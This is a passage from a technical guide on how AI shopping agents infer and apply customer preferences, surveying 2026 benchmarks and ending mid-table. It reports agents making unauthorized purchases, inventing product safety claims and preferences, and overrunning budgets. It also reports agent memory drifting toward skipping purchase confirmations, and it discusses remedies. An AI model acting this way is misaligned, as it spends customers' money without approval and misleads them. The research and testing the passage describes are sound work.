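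An inferred budget is especially risky because it looks like permission to spend. Suppose a customer once paid $150 for running shoes, and an agent's software therefore enters "price limit: $150". When Shimizu and colleagues gave models an explicit limit and neutral or permissive instructions, the models bought about as readily when the price was 90% of the limit as when it was 12%, but almost never when it was 20% above the limit. The models would therefore probably treat the entry as permission to buy any suitable shoes for up to $135 or so, although the customer never set a limit. The field that authorizes payment should contain only an amount that the customer has stated or approved.

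People also differ in which purchases they would let an agent make automatically, and an agent can learn some of this from their decisions. A simple model trained on 30–40 of an annotator's own responses predicted whether they would allow an automatic purchase with a median accuracy of 79%. Other annotators' responses were much less useful for prediction. Shimizu and colleagues tested only one annotator across both fashion and hotels, and for that person a model trained on either domain failed on the other, so a customer's permission for one kind of purchase may not extend to another.

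Writing a customer's rules into the prompt helps but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them. Adding each annotator's rules reduced unauthorized purchases for all sixteen models, from 39–87% to 11–48% of the cases where the annotator hadn't allowed an automatic purchase. For payments, the shop's software should block the order until it has the required approval.

### Customers who don't know what they want yet

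So far, this section has described the burden of asking a customer who can answer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that customers often can't. In the paper's example, someone buying hiking boots doesn't know that the depth of the lugs, the raised parts of the sole, affects which terrain is safe. If the agent asks how deep the lugs should be, the customer has no preference to report.

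Saracay and colleagues divide product features into three groups, according to what a person needs before they can form a preference:

- For *search* features, such as price or size, a question is usually enough.
- For *experience* features, the person has to see examples. They may not know which neckline they like until they compare a few sweaters.
- For *credence* features, the person needs an explanation, such as how two fabrics differ.

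The same feature can belong to different groups for different people. In one study, 25 participants each answered questions about ten features of a sweater and could request examples or an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

The researchers built a benchmark, CoShop, on this idea. It has 300 simulated users, split equally among clothes, films and books. Each user has a target item taken from a real person's purchases or ratings. A clothing user starts with preferences on about four of the 37 features that matter, and forms others only if the agent asks, shows or explains the right thing. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches the catalog and recommends five items. The user then picks one using only the preferences they have formed,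 and the user and agent succeed if that item is the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when users were still forming their preferences. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could reveal every preference, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. None of the five models had a success rate above 56% in any of the three product areas.

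The models' main problem was how they communicated with users, not how well they searched. They asked plenty of questions, but GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said clearly. The models also showed examples but often left out the features users could have learned from, and they almost never explained technical ones. Some users didn't recognize the target even when it was among the five recommendations. For clothes, GPT-5.2 recommended the right item 65% of the time, but the user chose it only 56% of the time.

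Saracay and colleagues tested with two of the models whether the user's history could make up for these missing preferences. They describe the gains as minimal, but their results table shows lower success with the history in all six comparisons.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no history | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with history | 18% | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no history | 42% | 46% | 20% |
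| GPT-4.1-mini, with history | 34% | 24% | 14% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the drop from 46% to 24% is not. Users also formed fewer preferences when the agent had their history. The agents may have relied on the records and done less to help the user, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

The benchmark is somewhat artificial because a language model plays each user, preferences never change once formed, and only one item is correct. Finding that item in a large catalog is also much harder than reordering coffee. The results suggest that order history is a poor substitute for conversation when someone buys an unfamiliar type of product, but they aren't evidence against using it when the customer wants the same thing again.

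The cost rule can allow for customers who may not have an answer. Let $q$ be the chance that the customer can answer, and suppose that the agent shows its best guess if they can't. Asking then costs

$$C_{\text{ask}}=a+(1-q)\,C_{\text{show}}$$

For the running shoes, asking is still better than showing the guess straight away if $q$ is above about 59%. Nearly every adult can give a shoe size, so the agent should ask for it. A new runner may not know how much cushioning they need, so asking about that would probably waste their time.

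For such features, the agent could show two or three pairs and explain how they differ. In CoShop, replacing the agent's product descriptions with complete ones raised GPT-4.1-mini's average success from 36% to 46%. The original formula covers a different use of showing, in which the customer only has to spot a mistake. A customer without a preference can't tell that the guess is wrong, so $m$ is close to 1 and their approval is little evidence that the agent chose well.

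### How confirmation steps can disappear

An agent that remembers how customers like to shop may also come to ask less than it should. In their survey of persistent agents, Ding and colleagues warn that a preference for fast checkout, built up over many conversations, can turn into permission to skip the confirmation before a purchase, even if no single conversation grants it. The agent might first save "prefers quick checkout", later rewrite it as "avoid unnecessary questions", and finally treat the confirmation as unnecessary.

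The checkout example appears to be the survey's own illustration. For the general problem, the survey cites *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026), in which Xu, Du and colleagues measured changes to an agent's stored notes and instructions, not purchases. They simulated 24-turn conversations about everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, using four language models. They then scored the changes for signs that the agent would seek less approval, use its tools more widely or act with fewer checks.

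Ordinary conversations led to risky changes with all four models, although nobody was trying to attack the agent. Kimi K2.5 averaged a score of 4.52 in these conversations, compared with 4.64 in the most harmful type of conversation containing a planted instruction. Conversations based on real people's chats scored lower but still led to some risky changes, mostly in the agent's memory files.

The scores combine the severity of each change with weights that Xu and colleagues chose, and they tend to flag changes that people consider minor. The study is good evidence that an agent's notes can drift toward fewer checks, but the scores don't measure how often an agent would go on to buy something without permission.

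The cost rule could cause the same drift. A customer who likes fast checkout is probably more annoyed by questions than most customers are, so a builder might raise $a$ from 0.50 to 1.00. Showing the shoes, at 0.85, would then have a lower cost than asking, and the agent would stop asking for the size because of a remark about speed. That remark isn't evidence of whether size 9 is right or how much trouble a return would be.

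Xu and colleagues' remedy, StateGuard, uses other models to review each change to the agent's memory and undo the risky ones. Its strongest version cut the average scores to between 0.03 and 0.14 for less than half a cent per conversation. But it undid roughly half or more of the harmless changes, which would be a serious drawback for a shop that wants to remember sizes and brands. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead.

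A simpler option for payments is for the shop to keep the confirmation setting outside the memory that the agent can rewrite. The agent could save the customer's preference for fast checkout and use it to fill in their usual address and card. Only the customer could turn off confirmation, through a control that shows which purchases it covers and the maximum price.

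## Carrying the remembered preference through to the product chosen

Once an agent has settled on a value, whether by filling the gap or by asking, it still has to find a product that matches. This can take dozens of searches and page views, and the agent can lose track of the preference during any of them. Suppose an agent has correctly retrieved the fact that a customer grinds their own coffee and so needs whole beans. It searches for the usual brand, compares prices, finds a cheap two-pound bag and orders it, even though the listing says "ground".

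### Requirements from the request, the profile and questions

Du, Li and Zhang (2026), in *EComAgentBench*, tested how well agents keep hold of a customer's requirements during a long search. Their 662 tasks use real Amazon products and reviews, mostly electronics. Each task divides the requirements among three sources:

- The customer's request states some of them, often indirectly.
- A profile holds others, and the agent needs a tool call to read it.
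- The rest come out only if the agent asks the customer about the right subject.

The agent searches a catalog of 3.7 million products, reads product details and reviews, and recommends exactly one product. It can make up to 100 tool calls and ask up to ten questions.

In one task, a customer wants a wireless charger that reviewers say can charge a phone standing up or lying down. It must also have an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which means micro USB. The customer's profile adds that the charger should be black and work with smartphones. If asked, the customer adds that it should have a rating of at least 3.5 stars and USB connectivity.

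GPT-5.4 found the right charger in 32 tool calls. Only one of its five questions revealed a requirement, because the scripted customer responds to a fixed list of keywords. The agent rejected chargers that had the wrong connector or weren't compatible with the phone, then searched the reviews with shorter and shorter phrases until it found evidence of the two charging positions.

Each task has about ten requirements. A recommendation counts as correct if it is the intended product or if a judge model finds that it meets every requirement. The middle columns below show the percentage of requirements from each source that the recommended products met.

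| Model | Tasks correct | Request | Profile | Questions | Tasks finished | Questions asked per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 84.6% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 99.4% | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 88.7% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 97.7% | 2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 95.6% | 1.4 |
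| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 100.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 100.0% | 2.0 |

Every model did worse on requirements in the profile than on those in the request. Almost every model read the profile, and the instructions said that the profile contained requirements the product had to meet. Du and colleagues conclude that the models had difficulty using the information rather than getting it.

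The scores don't measure this precisely, because a product can meet a requirement that the agent never considered. GPT-5.4 never learned that the customer wanted USB connectivity, but the charger it chose had it. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely asked anything, yet its recommendations met 68.6% of the requirements that only a question could reveal. It probably found many of the intended products from other clues, and those products met the remaining requirements automatically. Agents may therefore have used the profile less than the table suggests. But the request includes some easy requirements, such as having "wireless charger" in the product title, which makes the gap between the columns look wider.

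The profile also lists the customer's preferences explicitly, in fields such as "color preference: black", so EComAgentBench tests whether an agent uses a preference, not whether it can infer one. An agent that works from past orders has to do both. If it infers the preference correctly 75% of the time and chooses a product that matches it 70% of the time, the customer gets what they wanted in only about 53% of orders, assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

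Indirectly worded requirements made tasks harder, but a higher total number of requirements did not. Across the seven models, average accuracy was 51.8% when the request had at most one indirectly worded requirement and 27.2% when it had three or more. A shopping agent could reduce this problem by translating preferences into the catalog's terms when it saves them. For example, "Micro USB" is much easier to search for than a description of the plug's shape.

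Requirements that depended on reviews had the lowest success rate of any type, at 33.7–67.4% depending on the model. Du and colleagues checked 104 failures in which the agent had retrieved review text for the product it recommended. The text contained the needed evidence in only 28 of them, so in most of these cases the agent recommended a product without having found evidence that it met the requirement.

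### Asking first or searching first

The GPT models in EComAgentBench asked questions earlier and searched less than Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. GPT-5.4 asked questions in every task, usually near the start, and ran about seven searches. The three non-GPT models ran about 15 to 17 searches and rarely asked anything. When they did, the first question came about halfway through.

Opus finished fewer tasks than GPT-5.4, but about 67% of its finished tasks were correct, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4. For a customer, no recommendation is usually better than a wrong purchase, so Opus's longer searches seem worthwhile. However, the models differ in more than style, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if Opus asked earlier or GPT-5.4 searched more.

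A shop could reasonably combine the two by having the agent first ask about any details it shouldn't guess under the cost rule, then search thoroughly with the answers. Asking halfway through wastes searches if the answer rules out everything found so far. Real customers might also lose patience with four questions about a charger, which the scripted customer in EComAgentBench never does.

### Preferences from old conversations

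EComAgentBench puts the customer's preferences in a short profile, but *Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) puts them in a long conversation history, where they are harder to find. Its benchmark uses about 1.3 million products from Lazada, an online marketplace. Each simulated customer has a history of about 56 conversations and 106,000 tokens, mostly about unrelated subjects. In one conversation, the customer discusses a product they need and says which features they want and which don't matter. Later they make a short request, such as "lizard repellent", without repeating these preferences.

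Half of the 1,000 tasks require a single product. The other half, called add-on deals, require several products that qualify for a voucher and fit a budget. On average, the single-product tasks have 2.1 preferences to satisfy and the add-on deals have 5.6.

The agent has four tools:

- *Memory search* finds short passages from past conversations.
- *Memory view* opens a whole conversation.
- *Product search* lists products with their titles, prices and sellers.
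- *Product view* shows the detailed attributes of a product.

It first uses the memory tools to list the customer's preferences and asks whether the list is right, then uses the list to search for products and check them. Between these two stages, a simulated customer may say that the list contains a mistake, or name the preferences that are wrong or missing without giving the correct values.

The table shows how often GPT-5 succeeded on the 200 test tasks, half of them single products and half deals.

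| What GPT-5 received | Single product | Add-on deal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage for everything | 73% | 32% | 52.5% |
| Two stages, no correction | 75% | 54% | 64.5% |
| Two stages, told only that there was a mistake | 78% | 59% | 68.5% |
| Two stages, told which preferences were wrong or missing | 80% | 60% | 70.0% |
| The conversations containing the preferences | 85% | 73% | 79.0% |

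Giving GPT-5 the right conversations raised its success rate from 64.5% to 79.0%, so finding them is part of the problem. It still failed on the other 21% of tasks, and better memory search alone would not fix those failures.

Separating the stages made a large difference for deals and little or none for single products. Writing down the customer's preferences before shopping probably helps an agent more when there are five or six to track than when there are two.

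### How GPT-5 failed

Yu and colleagues analyzed 69 failed attempts by GPT-5. A language model did the sorting, so the counts are approximate.

| Type of failure | Number | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified attributes | 27 | Claimed features that the product details didn't confirm |
| Same-shop errors | 11 | Combined products from different shops, although the voucher required a single shop |
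| Too many products | 9 | Recommended several items when the task asked for one |
| Invented product details | 8 | Gave specifications or prices that didn't come from its tools |
| Invented preferences | 7 | Treated fragments of conversation as settled preferences |
| Missing tool calls | 7 | Recommended products without looking them up |

The lizard repellent is an example of the first type. The customer lived on the ground floor with a toddler and a curious cat, and wanted something eco-friendly and odorless. The agent searched with these preferences and opened the details of one product, which listed only "With Lights, Portable, Eco-Friendly". But the agent inferred from the title in the search results that the device was ultrasonic and completely safe for people and pets, and told the customer so. A customer could easily have bought the device because of the safety claim.

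An agent can choose the right products and still exceed the customer's budget if it overlooks a voucher's requirement that they come from the same shop. One customer wanted a notebook, cereal and whiskey for no more than $21, using a voucher for half off orders above $22. The agent found products that cost $29.19 in total and calculated a discounted price of $14.60. But the products came from three different shops, which the agent could have checked because every search result included the shop's identification number. The voucher didn't apply, so the customer would have had to pay $8.19 more than the budget.

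Invented preferences begin in the memory stage. For an order that included network connectors, the agent searched its memory and got back single sentences, including one in which an assistant said that the brand "on these" was ZOERAX. The agent listed ZOERAX as the customer's preferred brand without opening the conversation it came from. It then began shopping with a requirement that the customer may never have had.

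A memory system can make the same mistake before the shopping agent starts. In one case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), a user ignored an assistant's suggestion and asked when their passport expired. LangMem saved the suggestion as a preference anyway. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents in the test followed the supposed preference without checking. Searching for a matching product wouldn't reveal this error, because the agent could find an audiobook that fitted the saved preference perfectly.

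### A reward for each tool call

Yu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make fewer of these mistakes. Reinforcement learning usually scores a model on its final answer. In a task with about nine tool calls, that gives the model little indication of which calls helped, so the team also scored each call.

For a tool call $u$, the score is the share of its results that are relevant:

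$$r(u)=\frac{\text{relevant results from }u}{\text{all results from }u}$$

For the memory tools, a relevant result is one from a conversation that contains the customer's preferences. For the product tools, it is one of the products that the benchmark's creators chose as an answer. If the product identifiers can't settle the question, a language model compares the features instead. The scores for the set of calls $\mathcal{U}$ are then averaged:

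$$R_{\text{tool}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}}r(u)$$

Suppose a memory search returns five passages, two of them from the right conversation, so the search scores 0.4. Opening only the right conversation scores 1. A product search that returns fifty products, including the intended one, scores 0.02, and opening the details of the intended product scores 1. The four calls average about 0.61.

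The total reward is

$$R=R_z+R_{\text{tool}}+R_{\text{fmt}}$$

Here $R_z$ scores the result of stage $z$, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ scores whether the output has the right format. For a single product, the agent earns one point in the first stage for answering the query and one for each preference it identifies, and the total is divided by the maximum possible. An agent that answers the query and identifies two of three preferences scores 3/4.

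Before training, the small model succeeded on 25.0% of tasks. Training on successful examples from GPT-4.1 raised this to 51.5%, and reinforcement learning based on the stage results and the format raised it to 59.5%. Adding the tool scores brought it to 63.5%, close to GPT-5's 64.5%.

Most of the improvement therefore came before the tool scores were added. The four-point gain from the tool scores is eight of the 200 test tasks, which could be partly chance. Yu and colleagues also report that the model made fewer tool calls, 8.5 per attempt instead of 9.2, so it didn't gain accuracy by searching more.

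The small trained model did better than GPT-5 on single products (84% against 75%) and worse on deals (43% against 54%). GPT-5 failed about nine single-product tasks because it recommended more than one item, which would account for the whole gap on single products. The trained model may simply have learned to follow the instruction to choose one.

The tool score also drops when an agent opens a similar product to rule it out, because that call scores zero even though the check is useful. The score doesn't compare the agent's claims with the product page either, a comparison that the lizard repellent case needed. A builder who adopts this method could add a separate score for each claim that the retrieved details support.

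### Remembering a preference without acting on it

GPT-5's failures include both mistakes about the preference and mistakes about the product. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) test each preference twice to separate remembering it from acting on it. The "Know" test is a direct question about the preference, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test is an ordinary request for which the preference should matter, such as help planning a spring picnic.

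The study tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented users. In different versions of the history, the user stated a preference outright, mentioned it in passing or only implied it. The main measure, the utilization rate, is the share of preferences passing the Know test that also pass the Act test.

Even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it remembered. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% with the full history and 54.6% with Mem0. A short fact seems easier for a weak model to apply than a sentence in a long conversation, although Mem0's short facts had lost important details in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's tests.

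The rate was especially low for health and medical preferences. With Mem0, the assistant acted on 44.8% of those it remembered, compared with 58.4% of the neutral ones it remembered. A grocery agent with the same weakness could correctly tell a user that they are allergic to peanuts and still add a peanut sauce to the cart.

Feng and colleagues then took the 722 cases in which the assistant with Mem0 had remembered a preference but not acted on it, and gave it more help:

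- Supplying the original conversation fixed 30.7% of the cases. Mem0 had failed to retrieve the relevant information for these requests.
- Stating the preference in a plain sentence fixed another 53.0%. The assistant had been unable to extract the preference from the conversation.
- In the remaining 16.2%, the assistant had the plain statement and still didn't act on it.

A builder can apply this result by having the agent's software repeat "this customer buys whole beans" when the model searches and again when it compares products, so the model doesn't have to find the preference in an old conversation each time. Xiang and colleagues likewise found that the memory behind a failure in their benchmark was usually relevant, and that the model went wrong when deciding what to do with it.

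The Act test probably overstates the harm to some customers. For example, one user who likes virtual-reality games asks how to spend $600 on a gaming setup. An assistant that recommends a better monitor fails unless the judge sees that the preference had some influence, even though the advice could be good. Overlooking an allergy is much more clearly harmful.

Ordering also requires exact values, which *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly. Its 400 tasks leave out details that a tool call needs but that appear earlier in the user's history. The agent's F1 score for those details was about 30.7 with the best retrieval method and about 53.8 when it was given the right memories. Shen and colleagues emphasize the improvement from better retrieval, but the agent still made many errors even with the right memories. The models were from the older Qwen2.5 family, so newer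 ones may do better.

A preference seems easier to carry through when it belongs in a defined field. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, supplying the right preferences raised the share of correct settings from 33% to 96%, but raised the share of replies that followed the user's preferences well only from 24% to 59%. A shopping agent should therefore pass "form: whole bean" to the shop's search filter whenever there is one, instead of relying on the model to apply the preference across fifty listings.

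### Checking each value before ordering

Agents can also lose a requirement when the customer changes it partway through. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulated shopping sessions in which customers revised budgets, rejected products and changed what they wanted. Customers who gave up early were mostly abandoning agents that had asked suitable questions but then lost track of the answers. In those sessions, agents averaged 0.23 out of 2 for keeping track of what the customer had said, compared with 0.98 in other sessions. Their scores for asking good questions differed much less, at 1.25 and 1.43.

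Yang and colleagues, some of whom work at JD.com, built an agent to address this. It keeps a separate list of current requirements and rejected products, and compares candidate products with it. It also links claims about a product to the latest catalog record. Final software checks rewrite unsupported claims and block recommendations based on outdated requirements.

The full agent succeeded in 82% of sessions, compared with 68% without the final guards and 61% without the list of requirements. The guards also limit repeated searches, so the 14-point difference doesn't come only from checking products. Language models played both the customers and the judge, and the sessions ended with a recommendation or an agreed plan instead of a real payment. Still, the results suggest that a check outside the model's reasoning is worth building.

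For an agent that fills gaps, the check should connect three things: the value it filled in, the record that value came from, and the product field that confirms it. Suppose a customer says "order more coffee" and the agent has chosen a bag. The check might produce this:

| Value | Source record | Product field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | Six of the last eight orders, none of them gifts | Brand: A | Confirmed |
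| Two-pound bag | The same six orders | Net weight: 32 oz | Confirmed |
| Whole beans | Customer's message: "I grind my own" | Form: ground | Contradicted |
| No hazelnut | Allergy that the customer entered in the profile | Allergens: blank | Not confirmed |
| Compostable bag | Assistant's suggestion, which the customer never answered | Packaging: compostable | Not a valid preference |

The agent can create and use such a table in five steps:

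1. It lists every value in the order, including defaults such as the delivery address, and marks which ones the customer stated in the current request.
2. It opens the source record for each filled value. The customer must have said or done something that supports the value, the record must still be active, and its scope must cover this purchase. This step removes the compostable bag from the requirements, although the packaging field matches.
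3. It opens the details for the exact size and version in the cart and compares the fields. A title isn't enough, and a blank field counts as unconfirmed.
4. It works in the other direction, looking through the customer's active records for anything relevant that the order ignores. "Order more coffee" has no obvious gap for an allergy, so the agent might otherwise leave the hazelnut out of the table.
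5. It checks the order as a whole, including the seller, the delivery date and the total after vouchers. In the whiskey example, comparing three shop numbers would have been enough to find the mistake.

If a product's details contradict a remembered preference, the agent should search for another product. It shouldn't present the contradiction as a small compromise unless the customer has said the detail is flexible. An agent worked this way in two example shopping runs in *OpenWebRL* (2026), one for men's brown clogs in size 10–10.5 and one for a black leather sofa. It rejected partial matches and finished only after verifying every requirement.

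If a value is unconfirmed, the agent should look for more evidence, such as in another part of the listing or on the manufacturer's page. If it finds none, it can use the cost rule to decide whether to show the customer the uncertainty or ask. A missing color may be tolerable for a cheap phone cable, but the missing allergen information in the coffee example should always stop the order.

Ordinary software can compare prices, sizes and shop numbers. This is easier if the memory holds exact values, like the records of Lu and colleagues, in which each brand, flavor, size or address corresponds to one field of a tool call. Some comparisons need a language model, such as recognizing that "I grind my own" means whole beans. A separate model does this better than the one that chose the product, as Shimizu and colleagues found when they checked purchases with weak evidence.

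Product fields can be wrong. The charger in EComAgentBench has "2-COIN" as its operating system, and a full-sized Canon camera in the same catalog has "Compact" as its form factor. For the camera, the judge reasonably relied on the title and other details. An agent can do the same for a harmless attribute if it notes the conflict, but it shouldn't use a product title to override or complete allergen information.

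This check adds little work to a long search because it covers only the product the agent is about to buy. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 34 tool calls per task in EComAgentBench, while checking the coffee might take one product view and a few record lookups. If the customer took a while to approve the order, the agent should repeat the check just before payment, since the seller, price or available size may have changed.

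## Testing how well an agent fills gaps

A builder can stop individual mistakes by checking each order before payment, but needs test cases with known right answers to learn how often the agent makes mistakes and which records cause them. In some of these cases, the right answer should be to ask the user.

### Pairs of histories that differ in one respect

One good way to build such a test is to write the cases in pairs. Both cases in a pair have the same request, and their histories differ only in one detail that should change what the agent does. Here is a pair for each of the four ways a record can mislead the agent.

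| What differs | Request | One history and the expected behavior | The other history and the expected behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent or old | "Order more coffee" | Six monthly orders of brand A, the latest three weeks ago. Reorder brand A. | The same six orders, the latest 18 months ago. Ask whether the customer still wants brand A. |
| Own use or gift | "Buy me another pair of running shoes" | Three pairs in size 9, all kept. Fill in size 9. | The same three pairs, each with a gift message to her brother. Ask for her size. |
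| One buyer or two | "Restock my protein bars" | Eight orders of peanut bars from the login that is asking. Add peanut bars. | The same eight orders from her partner's login. Ask which bars she wants. |
| Habit or one-off | "Add milk to my order" | Six orders of dairy milk, then one of oat milk with the message "I'm switching to oat." Add oat milk. | The same seven orders, but the message is "just for this delivery." Add dairy milk. |

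The builder should count a pair as passed only when the agent gets both halves right, because a crude rule can pass one half but not both. An agent that always reorders gets the recent coffee purchase right and the old one wrong, and an agent that always asks does the reverse. With the milk, choosing the one in the latest order works only for the customer who switched, and choosing the one ordered most often works only for the customer who didn't.

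The agent should see the two halves of each pair in separate sessions so that it can't compare them. It also helps to add control pairs in which the changed detail doesn't matter, such as coffee that arrived on a Tuesday instead of a Thursday. If the agent's behavior changes on these pairs too, it may be inconsistent rather than sensitive to the record.

The closest published design varies the situation instead of the history. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) wrote 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations, but the preference suits only one. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The models got both situations right in 23.6–66.4% of pairs when they chose from four written replies, and in 3.6–18.3% when they wrote their own answers, though the scoring rules differed. In 71.0–92.0% of pairs, the models' own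 answers used the preference in both situations.

In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market counter with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the sensible reply, the house drip, from a list, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. A multiple-choice test can make an agent look better than it is, so a shop should test the agent by having it fill a real cart instead.

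Lu, Wu and Zhang left out pairs in which the model offered one option for each situation without choosing. A shopping test should instead keep these hedged answers and count them as questions, because to a customer they are much like questions.

### Counting questions as well as mistakes

The test needs at least four counts:

- *Correct fills* are gaps for which the agent supplied a value the customer would accept.
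- *Wrong fills* need a separate count for silent ones, because the customer had no chance to catch them.
- *Questions asked* covers every detail the agent requested, even if it put several into one message.
- *Unneeded questions* are those about a gap that the record had already settled.

The last count requires a label on every gap saying whether the record settles it. Suppose the test has 25 pairs for each failure, or 200 cases with one gap each. The record settles 125 of the gaps, because both halves of the milk pairs have an answer on record and the other pairs have one in only one half. Three imaginary agents might score as follows:

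| Agent | Right orders | Correct fills | Wrong fills | Questions | Unneeded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 200 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 200 | 125 |
| Never asks | 130 (65%) | 130 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks selectively | 190 (95%) | 113 | 10 | 77 | 8 |

An agent that asks about everything will score best on a test that measures only accuracy, although it is no more useful than an order form. Simulated customers worsen this problem because they answer every question correctly and never get annoyed.

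Whether the selective agent is the better choice depends on how much a wrong fill costs. If each question costs the customer 50 cents of trouble, always asking costs $100 over the 200 cases. The selective agent costs $68.50 if a wrong fill costs $3, but $138.50 if a wrong fill costs $10. The two agents cost the same when a wrong fill costs about $6, so the builder should compare agents separately for cheap and expensive mistakes.

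*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts labels of this kind on 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, including a grocery service and an online shop. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the history shows which restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. Where possible, the intended values differ from the app's defaults, so an agent is less likely to succeed by luck.

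The table shows how often agents got everything right, what share of the necessary questions they asked, and what share of their questions were necessary. In the last row, the agent had to look for unanswered questions before starting the task.

| Agent | Tasks fully right | Necessary questions asked | Questions that were necessary | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% | 0.35 |
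| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% | 0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |

When Claude Sonnet 5 asked questions first, its success rose by nearly 15 points, but more than half of those questions were unnecessary. A test that measured only success would show the improvement but not how often the agent asked users unnecessary questions.

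The agents often failed without noticing that there was a choice to make. One agent had to book a round trip for a user who hadn't given dates, and it kept the dates the app had filled in. More history helped agents infer preferences but didn't solve this problem. As Qwen3.8-27B received more history, the share of necessary questions it asked fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. A long order history could likewise make a shopping agent ask less about things the history doesn't show.

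The labels in iPrefBench are clearer than a shop could expect its own to be. When the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, reviewers changed the records until they supported one answer. If a customer bought brand A six times out of eight, the right label is less clear. In cases like that, a builder could accept either a question or a guess that the agent discloses, and count it as a failure only when the agent fills the gap without telling the customer.

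Some of the customer's effort goes into correcting bad answers. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user who keeps adding information until the response meets their preference. Counting those extra messages would show how many corrections each agent needs, though a real customer might give up before getting a good answer.

### How many cases and how many runs

The selective agent made 10 wrong fills in 200 cases, or 5%, but another 200 cases would probably give a slightly different number. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of cases, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

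$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For the selective agent, this gives 5% ± 3 points. A new version that makes six wrong fills instead of ten may therefore be no better. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 1,800 cases.

The results for each type of failure are even less certain. The test has only 50 gift cases, and an agent that makes no mistakes on them could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%.

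The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the builder writes 200 cases from only 20 invented households, an agent that misreads one household may fail all ten of that household's cases, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Lu, Wu and Zhang allowed for this by resampling their pairs in groups that share a preference. A shop could similarly resample its cases by household.

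One run per case isn't enough either, since an agent can choose differently when it gets the same request again. If it succeeds 80% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of four successes in a row is

$$0.8^4\approx0.41$$

Runs of the same case usually aren't independent, because some cases are harder than others. If the agent always succeeded on 80% of the cases and always failed on the rest, it would still average 80%, but it would succeed four times in a row on 80% of the cases. The builder has to repeat each case to distinguish this agent from one that fails unpredictably. An agent that fails unpredictably may need stricter software checks, while one that always fails on gifts needs a better way to handle them.

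Small error rates also add up over repeat orders. If an agent has a 5% chance of filling a gap wrongly in each order, a customer who orders coffee monthly would have only a 54% chance of a year without an error.

### VitaBench 2.0

Most benchmarks cover only part of gap filling. STALE tests unannounced changes, MPT tests values missing from tool calls, and OP-Bench tests unwanted personalization. EComAgentBench (Du et al.) splits requirements among the request, the profile and follow-up questions. Shopping Companion (Yu et al.) requires the agent to find preferences in old conversations before it searches for products.

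*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) is the large test that comes closest to covering the whole job of filling gaps. It has 56 invented users with 2,286 preferences in total, and 819 tasks. Each user has 10 to 20 tasks, given in chronological order, which involve deliveries, local shops and services, and travel bookings. The agent has 66 tools for searching, ordering and paying.

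The agent never sees the list of preferences. It has to infer them from conversations and from logs of searches, orders and reviews, which average 2,093 events per user over about four years. About 20% of the events are misleading or irrelevant, such as aimless browsing, orders placed for other people, short-lived interests and canceled purchases.

Between tasks, new events occur and users' preferences change. On average, a user gains about 36 preferences, drops eight and modifies five. One user, a teacher, at first likes fruit tea in general, then tells the assistant that only watermelon still tastes refreshing and to choose that flavor from now on.

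Some tasks also require the agent to ask a question. In one, a user who can drink strong coffee in the morning but only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon asks for a coffee before a meeting on the 26th. The agent has to find this preference and then ask what time the meeting is.

GPT-4.1 plays the user and judges the result against a list of criteria. The table shows the average success rate over four runs, then the share of tasks that succeeded on all four. The tested models had extended reasoning turned on for these results.

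| Model | Full history | Agent-written memory | Retrieval |
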